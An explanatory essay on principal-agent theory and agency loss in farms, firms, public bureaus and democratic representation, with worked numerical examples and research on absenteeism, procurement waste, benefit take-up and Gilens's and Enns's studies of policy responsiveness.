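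The fixed sum, a, decides how the two men divide the 0.25. The landlord has to leave the tenant at least as well off as in his next-best occupation, and has no reason to leave him better off. A tenant with nowhere else to go may therefore receive almost none of the surplus, even though the landlord can't farm without a tenant. This is a problem for the view that institutions treat people well because they need those people. In the model, a person who is needed is guaranteed only what he could get elsewhere, so the tenant's benefit depends on how many other landlords want tenants.

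The figure of one half depends on the numbers chosen. The fraction of the ideal surplus that remains is 1/(1 + r c s²), so if r c s² were 0.1 instead of 1, about 91% would remain. The model therefore explains why there is a loss but not how large losses are in practice. Real contracts also don't follow the model closely. Arrow pointed out that the best terms depend on the weather and on how much effort raises output, which vary from region to region, and that actual contracts are far simpler than the theory predicts.

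### Work that is hard to measure

A tenant farmer has a single task whose output the landlord can measure, but teachers, nurses and officials have several duties, some of which produce nothing measurable. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that in such jobs, strong rewards for the measurable duties can be worse than not rewarding performance at all.

One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Imagine a teacher who divides her week between drilling pupils for the test and teaching them to reason and write. On a fixed salary she still works a reasonable number of hours, because most people don't dislike all work, and she is willing to divide them as the school asks. Once the school pays a bonus for test scores, only drilling earns her extra money, so she moves hours towards it. In the simplest version of the model she moves all of them. She may work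 longer than before and still teach her pupils less of what matters. Some teachers go further and cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography pupils answers to the state's basic-skills tests to improve her performance rating. That is one case of an extreme response, but the model also covers teachers who would never cheat. The imaginary health service that put easy operations first to improve its waiting-time statistics had the same problem.

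Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be the best contract even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their proof concerns a worker with one measured task and one unmeasured task, and it needs two conditions. The work must be worthless without the unmeasured task, and the two tasks must compete for the same hours. If drilling students for tests made it easier to teach them reasoning, the school should reward test scores more strongly. So opponents of test-based pay have a good argument only where drilling takes time from teaching reasoning, and finding out where it does requires evidence from classrooms.

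An employer can also avoid the problem by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another, or by forbidding distractions instead of rewarding attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom expected employers to rely heavily on such restrictions where they can't assess performance well. Flat salaries and rules about the use of time are common in public agencies. They may be a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure, though critics often treat them as symptoms of bureaucratic decay.

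Holmstrom and Milgrom also cited evidence from fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10% of sales, whereas the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit reward for sales or profit. They argued that a franchisee owns the business and loses money if it runs down, so the chain can safely let him profit from each extra sale. An employed manager with the same reward might chase sales and neglect the restaurant. The pattern fits the model, but chains choose which restaurants to keep, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect pay.

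### Many principals with little at stake

The landlord keeps whatever he gains by supervising his tenant. But when a citizen makes an institution serve its members better, all the members benefit, including those who did nothing. Each therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, as the economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained in *The Logic of Collective Action*.

Suppose a city of a million taxpayers overpays a contractor by $10 million for a road. Each taxpayer loses $10. An investigator who could recover the money for $50,000 would be well worth hiring for the city, but a resident who hired him herself would spend $50,000 to get back $10. The contractor stands to keep the whole $10 million and can afford a good lawyer.

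In a dictionary article, *collective action* (2008), Olson explained that if ten identical people share an interest, each gets a tenth of the benefit of anything he does for the group, and if a million share it, each gets a millionth. He observed that no major country has a majority of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for consumers. The unemployed and most taxpayers are no better organised, while doctors, lawyers and small groups of large firms are usually better organised. A minister who responds to everyone who approaches him will therefore hear much more from some of his principals than from others.

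Olson's argument is a different explanation for the empty party meetings that Michels blamed on the incapacity of the masses. A capable member may stay home because her attendance would hardly change the outcome. More education would make attending easier, but it would not remove this reason for staying home.

Olson applied the same reasoning to companies. Shareholders have the legal power to dismiss bad managers, but someone with a very small stake gains almost nothing by campaigning for it. He noted an exception for the shareholder who wants the manager's job, since that shareholder would personally get the benefit of winning it. This exception helps explain why two-party competition worked in the American printers' union. The party out of office wanted the posts, so it watched the officers, and the other members benefited without much effort.

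The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, the thesis is false. Millions of people vote, although one vote almost never decides an election, and many give time or money to campaigns that would do equally well without them. Olson's answer for organisations that charge dues was that they offer selective incentives, which reward or penalise individuals according to whether they contribute. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, and some American farm organisations deduct their dues from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives. But these incentives don't explain why people vote where voting brings no reward and abstaining no penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds that a small part of a large group may gain enough to make acting worthwhile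 even if nobody else helps, although its members then have to organise themselves. The evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that large groups supervise their agents much less than their combined stake would justify.

### Chains of delegation

Citizens also delegate to agents who then delegate to others. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) compares 17 West European countries and divides the chain from voters to civil servants into four stages, one of which is the cabinet's delegation to individual ministers. Most citizens deal with someone further down, such as a clerk in a benefits office, which adds a fifth stage.

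If each of the five links kept 90% of the intent that reached it, 59% would arrive (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At 95% per link, 77% would arrive, and at 80%, 33% would. These figures are illustrative. They assume that every link loses the same proportion and that no link restores what an earlier one lost.

Real chains can do better than this, because a clerk who knows her district may soften a badly drafted rule, and courts and ombudsmen let citizens bypass several links. They can also do worse, because a long chain makes it harder to know whom to blame. In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan model a legislator who can decide a policy himself or leave it to an expert official. Under some conditions, delegating gives him plausible deniability with voters, so he may do it to protect himself even when the official will decide badly. The mathematical model shows that this motive can exist, but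 not how often it prevails.

Strøm (2000) argued that parliamentary government copes better with adverse selection than with moral hazard. It may be good at keeping unsuitable people out of office but less good at controlling what officeholders do. He added that its screening devices were decaying, so if he was right, parliamentary government has become weaker at the task it used to handle better.

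### What narrows the gap

Audits reduce agency loss by making hidden actions easier to see. If an inspector could cut the variance of the noise on the farm from 1 to 0.25, the tenant's best share would rise to 0.8 and the surplus to 0.4. If the inspector cost 0.05, the net surplus would be 0.35, compared with 0.25 without an inspector. The remaining agency loss would be 0.15, made up of 0.05 for monitoring and a residual loss of 0.10, which includes the cost of risk. However, auditors find missing money more easily than poor judgement, and an agent who knows what they will check may neglect everything else. Auditors are also agents, so they need monitoring too.

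Competition restrains agents by making them replaceable. Jensen and Meckling argued, without measuring the effect, that a manager can stray further from the owners' interests the more it costs to replace him. Michels gave a similar explanation for why experienced party leaders had so much power. Jensen and Meckling also held that a manager who owns only part of a firm will run it below its full value even if the firm faces fierce competition for customers, but that competition for his own job does restrain him. A public agency with a monopoly can still have that kind of competition if outsiders can apply for its senior posts.

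Reputation and professional ethics explain much of what the farm model leaves out. Arrow observed that medicine fits the theory almost perfectly, yet doctors' fees don't depend on whether patients recover, and malpractice liability changes this only slightly. He thought that doctors learn professional ethics in training, and that formal punishments and the fear of a bad name then reinforce it. Patients can learn much more about a surgeon from a record of a thousand operations than from one death, but reputation works only if they can see that record and choose somebody else. Reputation does much less to restrain an official whose name the public never learns.

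An institution can also look for staff who care about the work. Suppose the landlord finds a tenant for whom each unit of effort brings satisfaction worth 0.5. He supplies half a unit of effort with no share of the harvest, as much as the ordinary tenant supplies for a half share, and he bears no risk. The surplus is 0.375 instead of 0.25, even without counting his satisfaction. If AI systems took over the staff's work, the institution would have to replace this commitment. Commitment is hard to recruit for, though, because every applicant has a reason to claim it. Committed staff may also want something different from what the public wants, as when an official who believes in her agency's mission presses for a larger budget than taxpayers would choose.

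### Doing without agents

A large agency loss doesn't imply that principals would do better without agents. The landlord could avoid the loss by farming the land himself, but if effort costs him four times as much as it costs the tenant, because he is old or has never ploughed a field, his best surplus is 0.125. That is half the surplus he and the tenant produce together, even after the losses from shirking and risk. He would do at least as well alone only if effort cost him no more than twice what it costs the tenant.

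Jensen and Meckling argued that agency costs don't by themselves make a firm inefficient. The owner in their account sells shares to fund a profitable project that he can't afford by himself, and he accepts the agency costs because the project is worth more to him than they are. They compared people who call this arrangement wasteful to somebody who condemns the world because iron ore isn't free. To show that the arrangement is inefficient, they argued, a critic would have to describe a workable alternative that costs less and explain why it had not already replaced the existing one.

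That last demand is reasonable for firms but much less so for governments. Investors who expect a manager to waste money pay less for his firm's shares, so the owner who sells them bears the cost of the waste and has good reason to limit it. Citizens get no such discount. Most are born into their state and can't easily move to a cheaper one, and some of the people Arrow counted as principals, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory, never agreed to anything. A wasteful public arrangement can therefore last a long time, and its survival is weak evidence that it is the best available.

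## How far public agencies depart from their purpose

Citizens can't sell their share in a wasteful public agency, so the people who run it may have a good deal of freedom. The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known account of how they use that freedom. He argued in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and the book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that they make their agencies, which he called bureaus, too large.

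### The budget-seeking bureau

Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, provided it covers the cost of what the bureau promises. He argued that salary, reputation, power and the ease of running the bureau all rise with the budget, and that even an official who cares only about the public good needs money to do more of it. He also assumed that a bureau offers the legislature a whole year's work for a whole year's budget, rather than selling its output piece by piece.

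Suppose the bureau inspects restaurant kitchens. The legislature would pay at most 100Q − Q² for Q inspections, so each one is worth 2 less than the one before. The first is worth 99, the twentieth 61 and the fortieth 21. Each inspection costs 60. The legislature should therefore buy 20, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, leaving a surplus of 400.

The head of the bureau instead offers 40 inspections for 2,400. This is both what they cost and what they are worth to the legislature, so the surplus is zero. The first 20 inspections still bring a gain of 400, but the next 20 cost 1,200 and are worth only 800, which cancels that gain. A legislature that can only accept or reject the offer has no reason to reject it, but the public is no better off than if nobody inspected kitchens.

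The legislature would do better to ask for 20 inspections, but it doesn't because only the bureau knows what they cost. As David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau exaggerates the cost of any smaller output. If its head claims that 20 inspections would cost 1,600, the legislature sees nothing to gain by asking for the smaller number.

An auditor would find no fault with this bureau, since its 40 inspections really do cost 2,400. If each inspection cost only 40, however, the bureau's budget would exceed the cost of its work. A budget equal to the legislature's valuation would then cover the cost of up to 60 inspections, but the fiftieth is worth almost nothing to the legislature and later ones have negative value. The largest budget the bureau can get is therefore 2,500, for 50 inspections that cost only 2,000. Niskanen called the other 500 "fat",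 and the bureau has no reason to find out its true costs or reveal them.

In the 1971 book, Niskanen concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. To restrain them, he proposed that bureaus compete for each other's work, that senior officials earn more when they deliver the same output on a smaller budget, and that governments hire private firms for some services.

### Better-informed legislatures and different ambitions

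*Bureaucracy and Public Economics*, a review of Niskanen's work, points to his assumption that the legislature is passive and doesn't monitor the bureau carefully or weigh alternatives. Real legislators can look up last year's costs, ask what a neighbouring state pays, and listen to restaurant owners who complain about too many visits. Even rough knowledge helps a lot. If the legislature knows only that an inspection can't cost more than 70, it can order 15 at 70 each. It then pays 1,050 for inspections worth 1,275, and the surplus of 225 is over half of what it could get with perfect knowledge.

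In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, the political scientists Miller and Moe examined the range of bargains that a bureau and a legislature might reach. They showed that a bureau can seek the largest budget without producing too much, and that competition and privatisation don't necessarily help. The outcome depends mainly on how the legislature behaves. Their argument considerably weakens Niskanen's prediction, but part of the problem then lies with legislators, who may like a large bureau because it spends money in their districts.

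Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials want large budgets. He set out his alternative theory, "bureau-shaping", most fully in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). Most of a pensions ministry's budget goes straight to pensioners, so a 10% rise does little for the officials who administer it. Managing thousands of clerks is also dull and risky. Dunleavy expected senior officials to prefer small, sociable offices close to ministers, where they can work on policy, and to hand routine work to other bodies. From 1988 the British government moved much of its routine work into executive agencies. The reform fits his theory, although ministers wanted it too. If he is right, there is a greater danger that the state's ablest officials will take no interest in routine work such as kitchen inspections than that the state will do too much of it.

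Niskanen later revised his theory in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, arguing that officials maximise the discretionary budget rather than the total budget. The discretionary budget is the difference between what the legislature grants and what the work costs. In the kitchen example, that difference is greatest at 20 inspections, for which the bureau can charge 1,600 and keep 400. The public then gets the right number of inspections but pays too much for them.

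| Case | Inspections | Worth | True cost | Budget | Surplus for the public | Left for the bureau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect servant | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 | 0 |
| Seeks the largest budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeks the largest discretionary budget | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 0 | 400 |
| Legislature offers 70 each | 15 | 1,275 | 900 | 1,050 | 225 | 150 |

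Self-seeking bureaus that overcharge and those that overproduce are equally bad for the public. Researchers can detect overcharging by comparing prices, but overproduction is much harder to detect because nobody can observe what an extra inspection is worth. Niskanen suggested comparing bureaus with private firms that offer the same service, such as hospitals or refuse collectors, but admitted that fair comparisons would be hard to make. Most of the good evidence therefore concerns simpler questions, such as whether staff come to work and how much an office pays for paper.

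### Rules that become ends and queues that ration

Agencies can also fail the public without anyone wanting money or status. The sociologist Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) starts from Max Weber's ideal office, in which clerks put each person into the right category and apply general rules instead of deciding every case afresh. Merton thought that training, promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension teach officials to value obedience to the rules for its own sake, even when it defeats the rules' purpose. Michels saw the same goal displacement in party leaders, though for them the organisation itself, rather than its rules, replaced the original goal.

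Merton's best example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because he had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence by going to Antarctica with an American expedition.

A simpler explanation for much of this behaviour is that superiors punish broken rules more reliably than bad results. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, asked government purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, which mistakes would harm their careers. The officers named incomplete paperwork as a severe obstacle much more often than overpaying, although value for money is the stated purpose of purchasing in the province's regulations. An officer who puts paperwork before price may fully understand the purpose of the job. If so, changing what superiors punish would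 help more than changing staff training.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) deals with teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who meet the public directly. They have more clients than they can serve properly, and a better service tends to attract still more, so extra staff don't necessarily relieve the pressure. Workers cope by rationing their help. They let queues grow, don't mention benefits people haven't asked for, treat whole groups of clients by routine, and spend their time on those most likely to succeed. A job adviser with 200 clients and time for 50 will probably pick those who are already nearly employable, much as the imaginary health service put easy operations first.

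Lipsky argued that these choices together are the policy the public receives, whatever the legislature wrote. They are often reasonable, since someone has to decide who waits, but they become drift when the worker decides based on her convenience or her statistics instead of the purpose of the service. An observer can't always tell which reason applied, so rationing is harder to measure than absence.

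### Absent teachers and health workers

For *Missing in Action* (Chaudhury, Hammer and colleagues, 2006), survey teams made unannounced visits to primary schools and clinics in poor and middle-income countries and recorded which of the staff who should have been on duty were there. On average, 19% of teachers were missing across Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda, from 11% in Peru to 27% in Uganda. Among health workers, surveyed in all of these countries except Ecuador, the average was 35%, and in India and Indonesia it was 40%.

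Some of these people were ill or away on official business, so the figures overstate truancy. They also understate the loss to pupils, because some teachers who were at school were not teaching. In India a quarter of government teachers were absent, and only about half of all teachers were teaching when the visitors arrived.

The usual model of agency loss assumes that effort is hidden, as a tenant's is from his landlord. It fits these schools badly because every parent in a village can see that the teacher hasn't come, but parents have no power over the teacher. Among nearly 3,000 Indian government schools, only one head teacher reported that the authorities had dismissed a teacher for repeated absence. Head teachers and doctors were also absent more often than their juniors, as we would expect if people are absent more when others can do less about it.

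### Overpaying for paper and desks

Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, studied what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods. They distinguished active waste, which benefits the official (through a bribe, for example), from passive waste, which benefits nobody and has causes such as red tape or poor management. In the working-paper version, they reported that central government paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods, with local government in between.

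A public body may overpay because its officials are corrupt or because they are bad at buying, and the price alone doesn't show which. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti separated the two causes with the help of Consip, a national agency that negotiated prices other public bodies could use. A corrupt official who buys through Consip gives up his bribe, so he has a reason to stay with his old supplier, while an incompetent one gives up nothing and saves himself trouble. The bodies that had been paying the most were the keenest to switch, which points to incompetence. Bandiera and her colleagues estimated that passive waste, which brings the official no benefit, made up 83% of all waste.

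The inference is indirect, because a corrupt official who fears an investigation might also switch to look clean, and the study would then count his earlier overpaying as passive. Standard goods such as paper are also probably a poor place to look for bribes, since their market prices are obvious, unlike that of a new motorway. The 83% is therefore not an estimate for Italian public spending as a whole.

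The survey data in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2024) are better than usual, because the national statistics institute collected the prices, about 80% of the bodies replied, and an official who lied could lose his job. The paper found that after Consip started work, prices fell by 22% among bodies that kept buying for themselves. The effect seems to have come mostly from information, since officials could see what a computer ought to cost once Consip's prices were public. It was strongest for less competent buyers of technically complex goods. But the working paper adds that a public benchmark also makes inflated prices look suspicious, so some of the fall may be due to less corruption.

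According to FREE Policy Briefs, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti estimated that Italy would save 21% of its spending on these purchases if every public body paid as little as the buyer at the tenth percentile, who pays less than about nine in ten of the others. If the state overpays to a similar degree for its other purchases, they estimated, the possible savings would be 1.6% to 2.1% of Italian GDP a year. Researchers writing for VoxEU, an economics website, estimated that cost overruns on American federal contracts would fall by about $13.5 billion if every bureau were as competent as the one at the 90th percentile.

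### When control is itself the waste

Offices in Punjab overpaid even though they were already tightly controlled. Before an office could pay a supplier, it had to send the papers to the Accountant General, a separate federal office, which could delay payment for months by asking for more documents. Bandiera, Best and colleagues persuaded the provincial government to loosen this control for some offices, chosen at random, and keep it for others.

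The experiment covered about 600 purchasing officers in 26 districts and more than 21,000 purchases of 25 common items, such as printing paper and cleaning products. One group of officers got more autonomy. They received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash to spend without prior approval, and an official checklist limited the documents that the Accountant General could demand for other purchases. A second group competed for bonuses, worth half a month's to two months' salary, for getting good value. A third group got both, and a control group got neither.

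Autonomy lowered prices by about 9%, with no sign that the officers bought worse goods. The bonuses lowered prices by about 3%, too little to distinguish from no effect. Bandiera, Best and colleagues calculated that the savings from autonomy in this fairly small group of offices would pay for five schools or 75 hospital beds.

Their explanation is that monitors are agents too. In their example, which uses imaginary prices for the same item, an honest officer working alone pays 100, and a dishonest or lazy one pays 123. A good monitor brings the bad officer's price down to 113. But a bad monitor delays payment or wants a bribe, which raises the honest officer's price to 135 and the bad officer's to 138. So prior approval helps only if the monitors are clearly better than the people they check, and in Punjab, as in most places, monitors and officers come from the same society and face the same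 temptations.

The results fit this account. Autonomy had no effect where the Accountant General's office approved payments promptly, but it lowered prices by about 13% on average where the office left many approvals until the last month of the financial year. The bonuses worked only where approvals were prompt. Bandiera, Best and colleagues did not plan this comparison before the experiment, so it deserves less confidence than the average effect. The officers also seem to have neglected purchasing before they had autonomy, since they spent 16% more time on it afterwards.

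The experiment doesn't show that agencies should abolish control. Auditors could still examine the cash purchases after the end of the year, and the cash came to only about a tenth of an average office's budget. The autonomy group was also studied for only one year, which is too short for the lack of advance checks to attract dishonest people to the job. But very high prices, which might indicate fraud, became no more common. In an article on the study, the economics website VoxDev concluded that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and that rigorous audits afterwards could replace them. This may not hold everywhere, because Bandiera, Best and colleagues also cite a cross-country study in which strict purchasing laws helped in most low-income countries and did harm in richer ones.

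### Benefits that people don't claim

Checks can also harm the people an agency exists to help. Many welfare systems make applicants prove that they qualify, which keeps out some eligible people as well as some ineligible ones. In 2024 the British Department for Work and Pensions estimated that only about 65% of the families entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, received it in the year to March 2023, and that up to 760,000 did not.

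The figure alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to paperwork. Some pensioners have never heard of the benefit, some would get only a few pounds a week, and some don't want to ask. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, 2019) reports an American experiment that separates some of these reasons. It covered about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but were not receiving it. Within nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter telling them they probably qualified and 18% of those who also got help with the application.

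Help with the forms therefore added seven percentage points, slightly more than information did. Still, 82% of those who got both did not enrol. The extra people who enrolled were, on average, less needy than those who enrolled without help. So paperwork is a barrier, but removing it would probably close only part of the gap in Britain, and the pensioners who need the money most might not be the first to benefit.

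### How large the shortfalls are

The measured shortfalls range from about a tenth to a little over a third, but the studies cover different countries and use different standards.

| Where | What fell short | Size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six poor and middle-income countries | Teachers at school | 19% missing | Everyone on duty present |
| Five of the same countries | Health workers at clinics | 35% missing | Everyone on duty present |
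| Italy | Prices of standard goods | 21% of spending | The buyer at the tenth percentile |
| Punjab, Pakistan | Prices of standard goods | About 9% | Similar offices with lighter checks |
| Great Britain | Families receiving Pension Credit | 35% missing | Every entitled family |

No agency meets a standard of full attendance or full take-up, since teachers fall ill and some pensioners would rather not claim. The Italian and Pakistani standards are more realistic because real offices met them, but they may be too lenient. Even the Italian buyers who paid the least may have overpaid, and the officers in Punjab still bought imperfectly after they gained some autonomy. Researchers tend to look where they suspect trouble, so these figures are probably worse than the average for public agencies.

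None of these agencies comes close to Niskanen's bureau, which leaves the public no better off than if it didn't exist. Four teachers in five were at school, and Italian offices got their paper. But these studies measure only whether an agency delivers what it has promised, not whether the public wanted that service or how much of it they wanted. An agency that inspected twice as many kitchens as it should, at a fair price and with all its inspectors at work, would pass all these tests.

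Income seems to explain part of the variation. Chaudhury, Hammer and colleagues found that staff were absent more often in poorer countries, and in the poorer states of India. But agencies in rich countries can also fall short. The share of entitled British families who went without Pension Credit was about the same as the share of health workers missing from clinics in the five poorer countries.

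## Whether government policy follows what citizens want

An agency can do its work on time and at a fair price even if hardly anyone wants the work done. Politicians, who answer to voters at elections, decide what agencies should do. Political scientists test how well this works by comparing opinion polls with the policies governments later adopt. The most famous result comes from the American political scientist Martin Gilens, who concluded that US policy ignores people on low and middle incomes when the affluent want something else. The political scientist Peter Enns (2026) reanalysed Gilens's data in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* and argued that they can't support this conclusion.

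### Responsiveness, congruence and influence

Much of this research fits a line to a large number of proposed policies:

chance of adoption = a + b × public support

The slope, b, measures responsiveness, or how much the chance of adoption rises as support rises. If b is 0.5, a proposal that 80% of people favour is 20 percentage points more likely to pass than one that 40% favour. If b is zero, support makes no difference. The intercept, a, raises or lowers the chance for every proposal, so a government with a high intercept adopts many changes whether or not people want them.

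Congruence is how often or how closely policy agrees with what people want, whatever the cause. If a dictator happens to like cheap bread and keeps its price where his subjects want it, his bread policy is congruent even though he isn't responding to them.

A positive slope between public support and policy doesn't prove that people's wishes influence policy. *Measuring Political Inequality* (Bartels, 2023) gives the example of defence. When a foreign threat grows, the public may want more spending on the armed forces, and the government may raise it on its own strategic judgement. Support and spending then rise together even if ministers ignore public opinion.

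People can also get the policies they want only because richer people want them too. Suppose a government always does what the affluent prefer, and most other people agree with the affluent on nine issues in ten. Most people then get their way 90% of the time without having any influence. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent, because the two groups rank proposals in much the same order. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), replied that policy doesn't match middle-class wishes often enough to keep middle-income Americans satisfied. Even a frequent match gives people little security, because they could stop getting what they want if the affluent changed their minds.

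### Gilens's 1,779 proposals

Gilens gathered 1,779 questions from national polls between 1981 and 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in policy, such as a fence along the whole Mexican border. For each proposed change, he estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years. He called people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than about nine in ten others, the affluent. Here, "the poor" means people at the 10th percentile. He published the results in a 2005 article and a 2012 book, *Affluence and Influence*.

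Across all the proposals, the slope was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. These slopes are in log-odds, a scale statisticians use because a chance can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. As before, a slope of zero means that support makes no difference.

Gilens thought these two figures understated the inequality. The income groups mostly liked the same proposals, so a government that listened only to the affluent would seem to respond to everyone. Support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among the poor and 0.94 with support among middle-income people, where 1 would mean that the two move exactly in line. Majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups took opposite sides on 185 of the 1,779 proposals, or about one in ten. The podcast Strength In Numbers mistakenly described the 0.94 correlation as the two groups agreeing 94% of the time.

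Gilens therefore kept only the proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the poor and the affluent, this left 723 proposals, on which the slope was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. As support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance of adoption rose from about 20% to 47%. The same rise in support among the poor raised the chance from about 34% to 35%. Gilens found much the same when he compared the middle with the affluent.

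In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page published *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which compared the influence of average citizens, the affluent and organised interest groups in a single statistical model. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", while economic elites and organised business have a great deal. News media asked whether the United States was an oligarchy. By Enns's count, more than 8,250 academic works have cited this research.

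### How a flat line can hide two rising ones

Four imaginary proposals show how a slope of zero can mislead:

| Proposal | Support among the poor (%) | Support among the affluent (%) | Chance of adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 60 |

The government seems to ignore the poor. They like D much more than A, yet both have a 60% chance of adoption, and the two proposals that half of the poor support also average 60%. A line fitted to all four points therefore has a slope of 0 for the poor, compared with 1 for the affluent.

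But the affluent like A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more than the affluent do. From A to B, support among the poor rises by 20 points, and so does the chance of adoption. The same happens from C to D. Within each pair, the slope for the poor is therefore 1, the same as for the affluent. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

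The table doesn't show that this government treats the two groups equally, though. The four chances would be as shown if the government considered only the affluent's support and added 10 points to it. They would also be as shown if it averaged the two groups' support and added 20 points for proposals the affluent liked more than the poor did. Both rules give the same chances because the groups' support differs by 20 points on every proposal. If 10% of the poor and 70% of the affluent supported a fifth proposal, the first rule would give it an 80% chance and the second would give it 60%.

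Real proposals have gaps of many sizes, which should help tell such governments apart. However, nobody can observe a proposal's chance of adoption, only whether it passed.

### Enns's reanalysis

Enns reproduced Gilens's figures exactly and found that Gilens's filter sorts the proposals much as the table does. If support for a proposal is over 10 points higher among the affluent than among the poor, support among the poor must be below 90%. If it is over 10 points higher among the poor, their support must be above 10%. The proposals that the affluent prefer therefore tend to have less support among the poor than the proposals that the poor prefer. The affluent preferred more of the proposals, and the ones they preferred passed more often. Together these facts flatten the line for the poor and steepen the line for the affluent.

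Enns corrected for this in two ways. He fitted a separate intercept for the proposals that the affluent preferred, which is like fitting a separate line to each pair in the table. The slope for the poor then rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the slope for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He also discarded proposals until the two kinds were spread equally over the range of support. This matching gave slopes of 0.44 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

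He then simulated 1,000 sets of proposals in which both groups' wishes counted equally, and analysed them as Gilens had. The typical result was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found. Gilens's method can therefore produce an estimate of no influence for the poor even when their wishes count as much as those of the affluent. However, the groups were equal only in the sense that both slopes were the same. The simulated government also gave a bonus to proposals that the affluent liked more, because the real data contain one.

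Other researchers had applied the method to men and women, and one of them concluded that policy moved against what women wanted. Enns found that the method also showed no policy response to Democrats or independents. If all these results were right, American governments would have spent two decades ignoring the poor, the middle class, women and the supporters of one of the two main parties. It is much more likely that the method is flawed.

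Correcting the fault doesn't show that the government responds to everyone. Enns also simulated a government that listened only to the affluent and one that listened only to the poor, and matched the proposals as before:

| Data | Method | Slope for the poor | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Gilens's filter | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Real | Filter and separate intercept | 0.33 | 0.31 |
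| Real | Filter and matching | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Simulated: both count equally | Gilens's filter | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Simulated: both count equally | Filter and matching | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Simulated: only the affluent count | Filter and matching | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Simulated: only the poor count | Filter and matching | 0.31 | 0.31 |

After matching, the three simulated governments look alike. Even on proposals that divide the poor and the affluent, the two groups' preferences are so similar (their correlation is 0.60) that a group without influence looks like one that has it. Enns concluded that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds to the poor, the affluent or both.

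Gilens and Page's joint model doesn't use the filter, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. Bartels had also criticized the filter, before Enns's article, but thought it did little harm because the joint model gave the same answer. The joint model has a different weakness, which is that its estimates for different income groups come from the same polls, so a loaded question that inflates one group's support will probably inflate the other's too. Gilens and Page corrected for these shared errors and described the uncorrected results as implausible. Enns argues that the findings depend heavily on how large the shared errors are, which nobody knows, and that Gilens and Page almost certainly overestimated them.

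A simpler test is to count how often each group gets its way when they disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did this in 2017 for the 185 proposals on which most middle-income people and most affluent people took opposite sides. The affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. The researchers called this close to a coin toss, but Bartels objected that we can learn almost nothing from so few cases. If we treat the 185 as a random sample, the margin of error is about seven points, so the true figure for the affluent could be anything from 46% to 60%. That range is consistent with either equal success or a clear advantage for the affluent.

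### The very rich

A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that the influence they had detected among the affluent actually belonged to millionaires and billionaires. For that to be true, the affluent would have to want the same policies as the very rich.

Enns checked this with a rare survey of very rich people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. On 66 policy questions, their views had a correlation of 0.67 with the general public's, compared with 0.94 between the affluent and middle-income people in Gilens's data. Given these two correlations, the correlation between the views of the affluent and the very rich can't exceed about 0.88, so the affluent must resemble middle-income people more than they resemble the very rich. This limit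 is only approximate because the calculation combines two different sets of questions, one of them asked only in the Chicago area.

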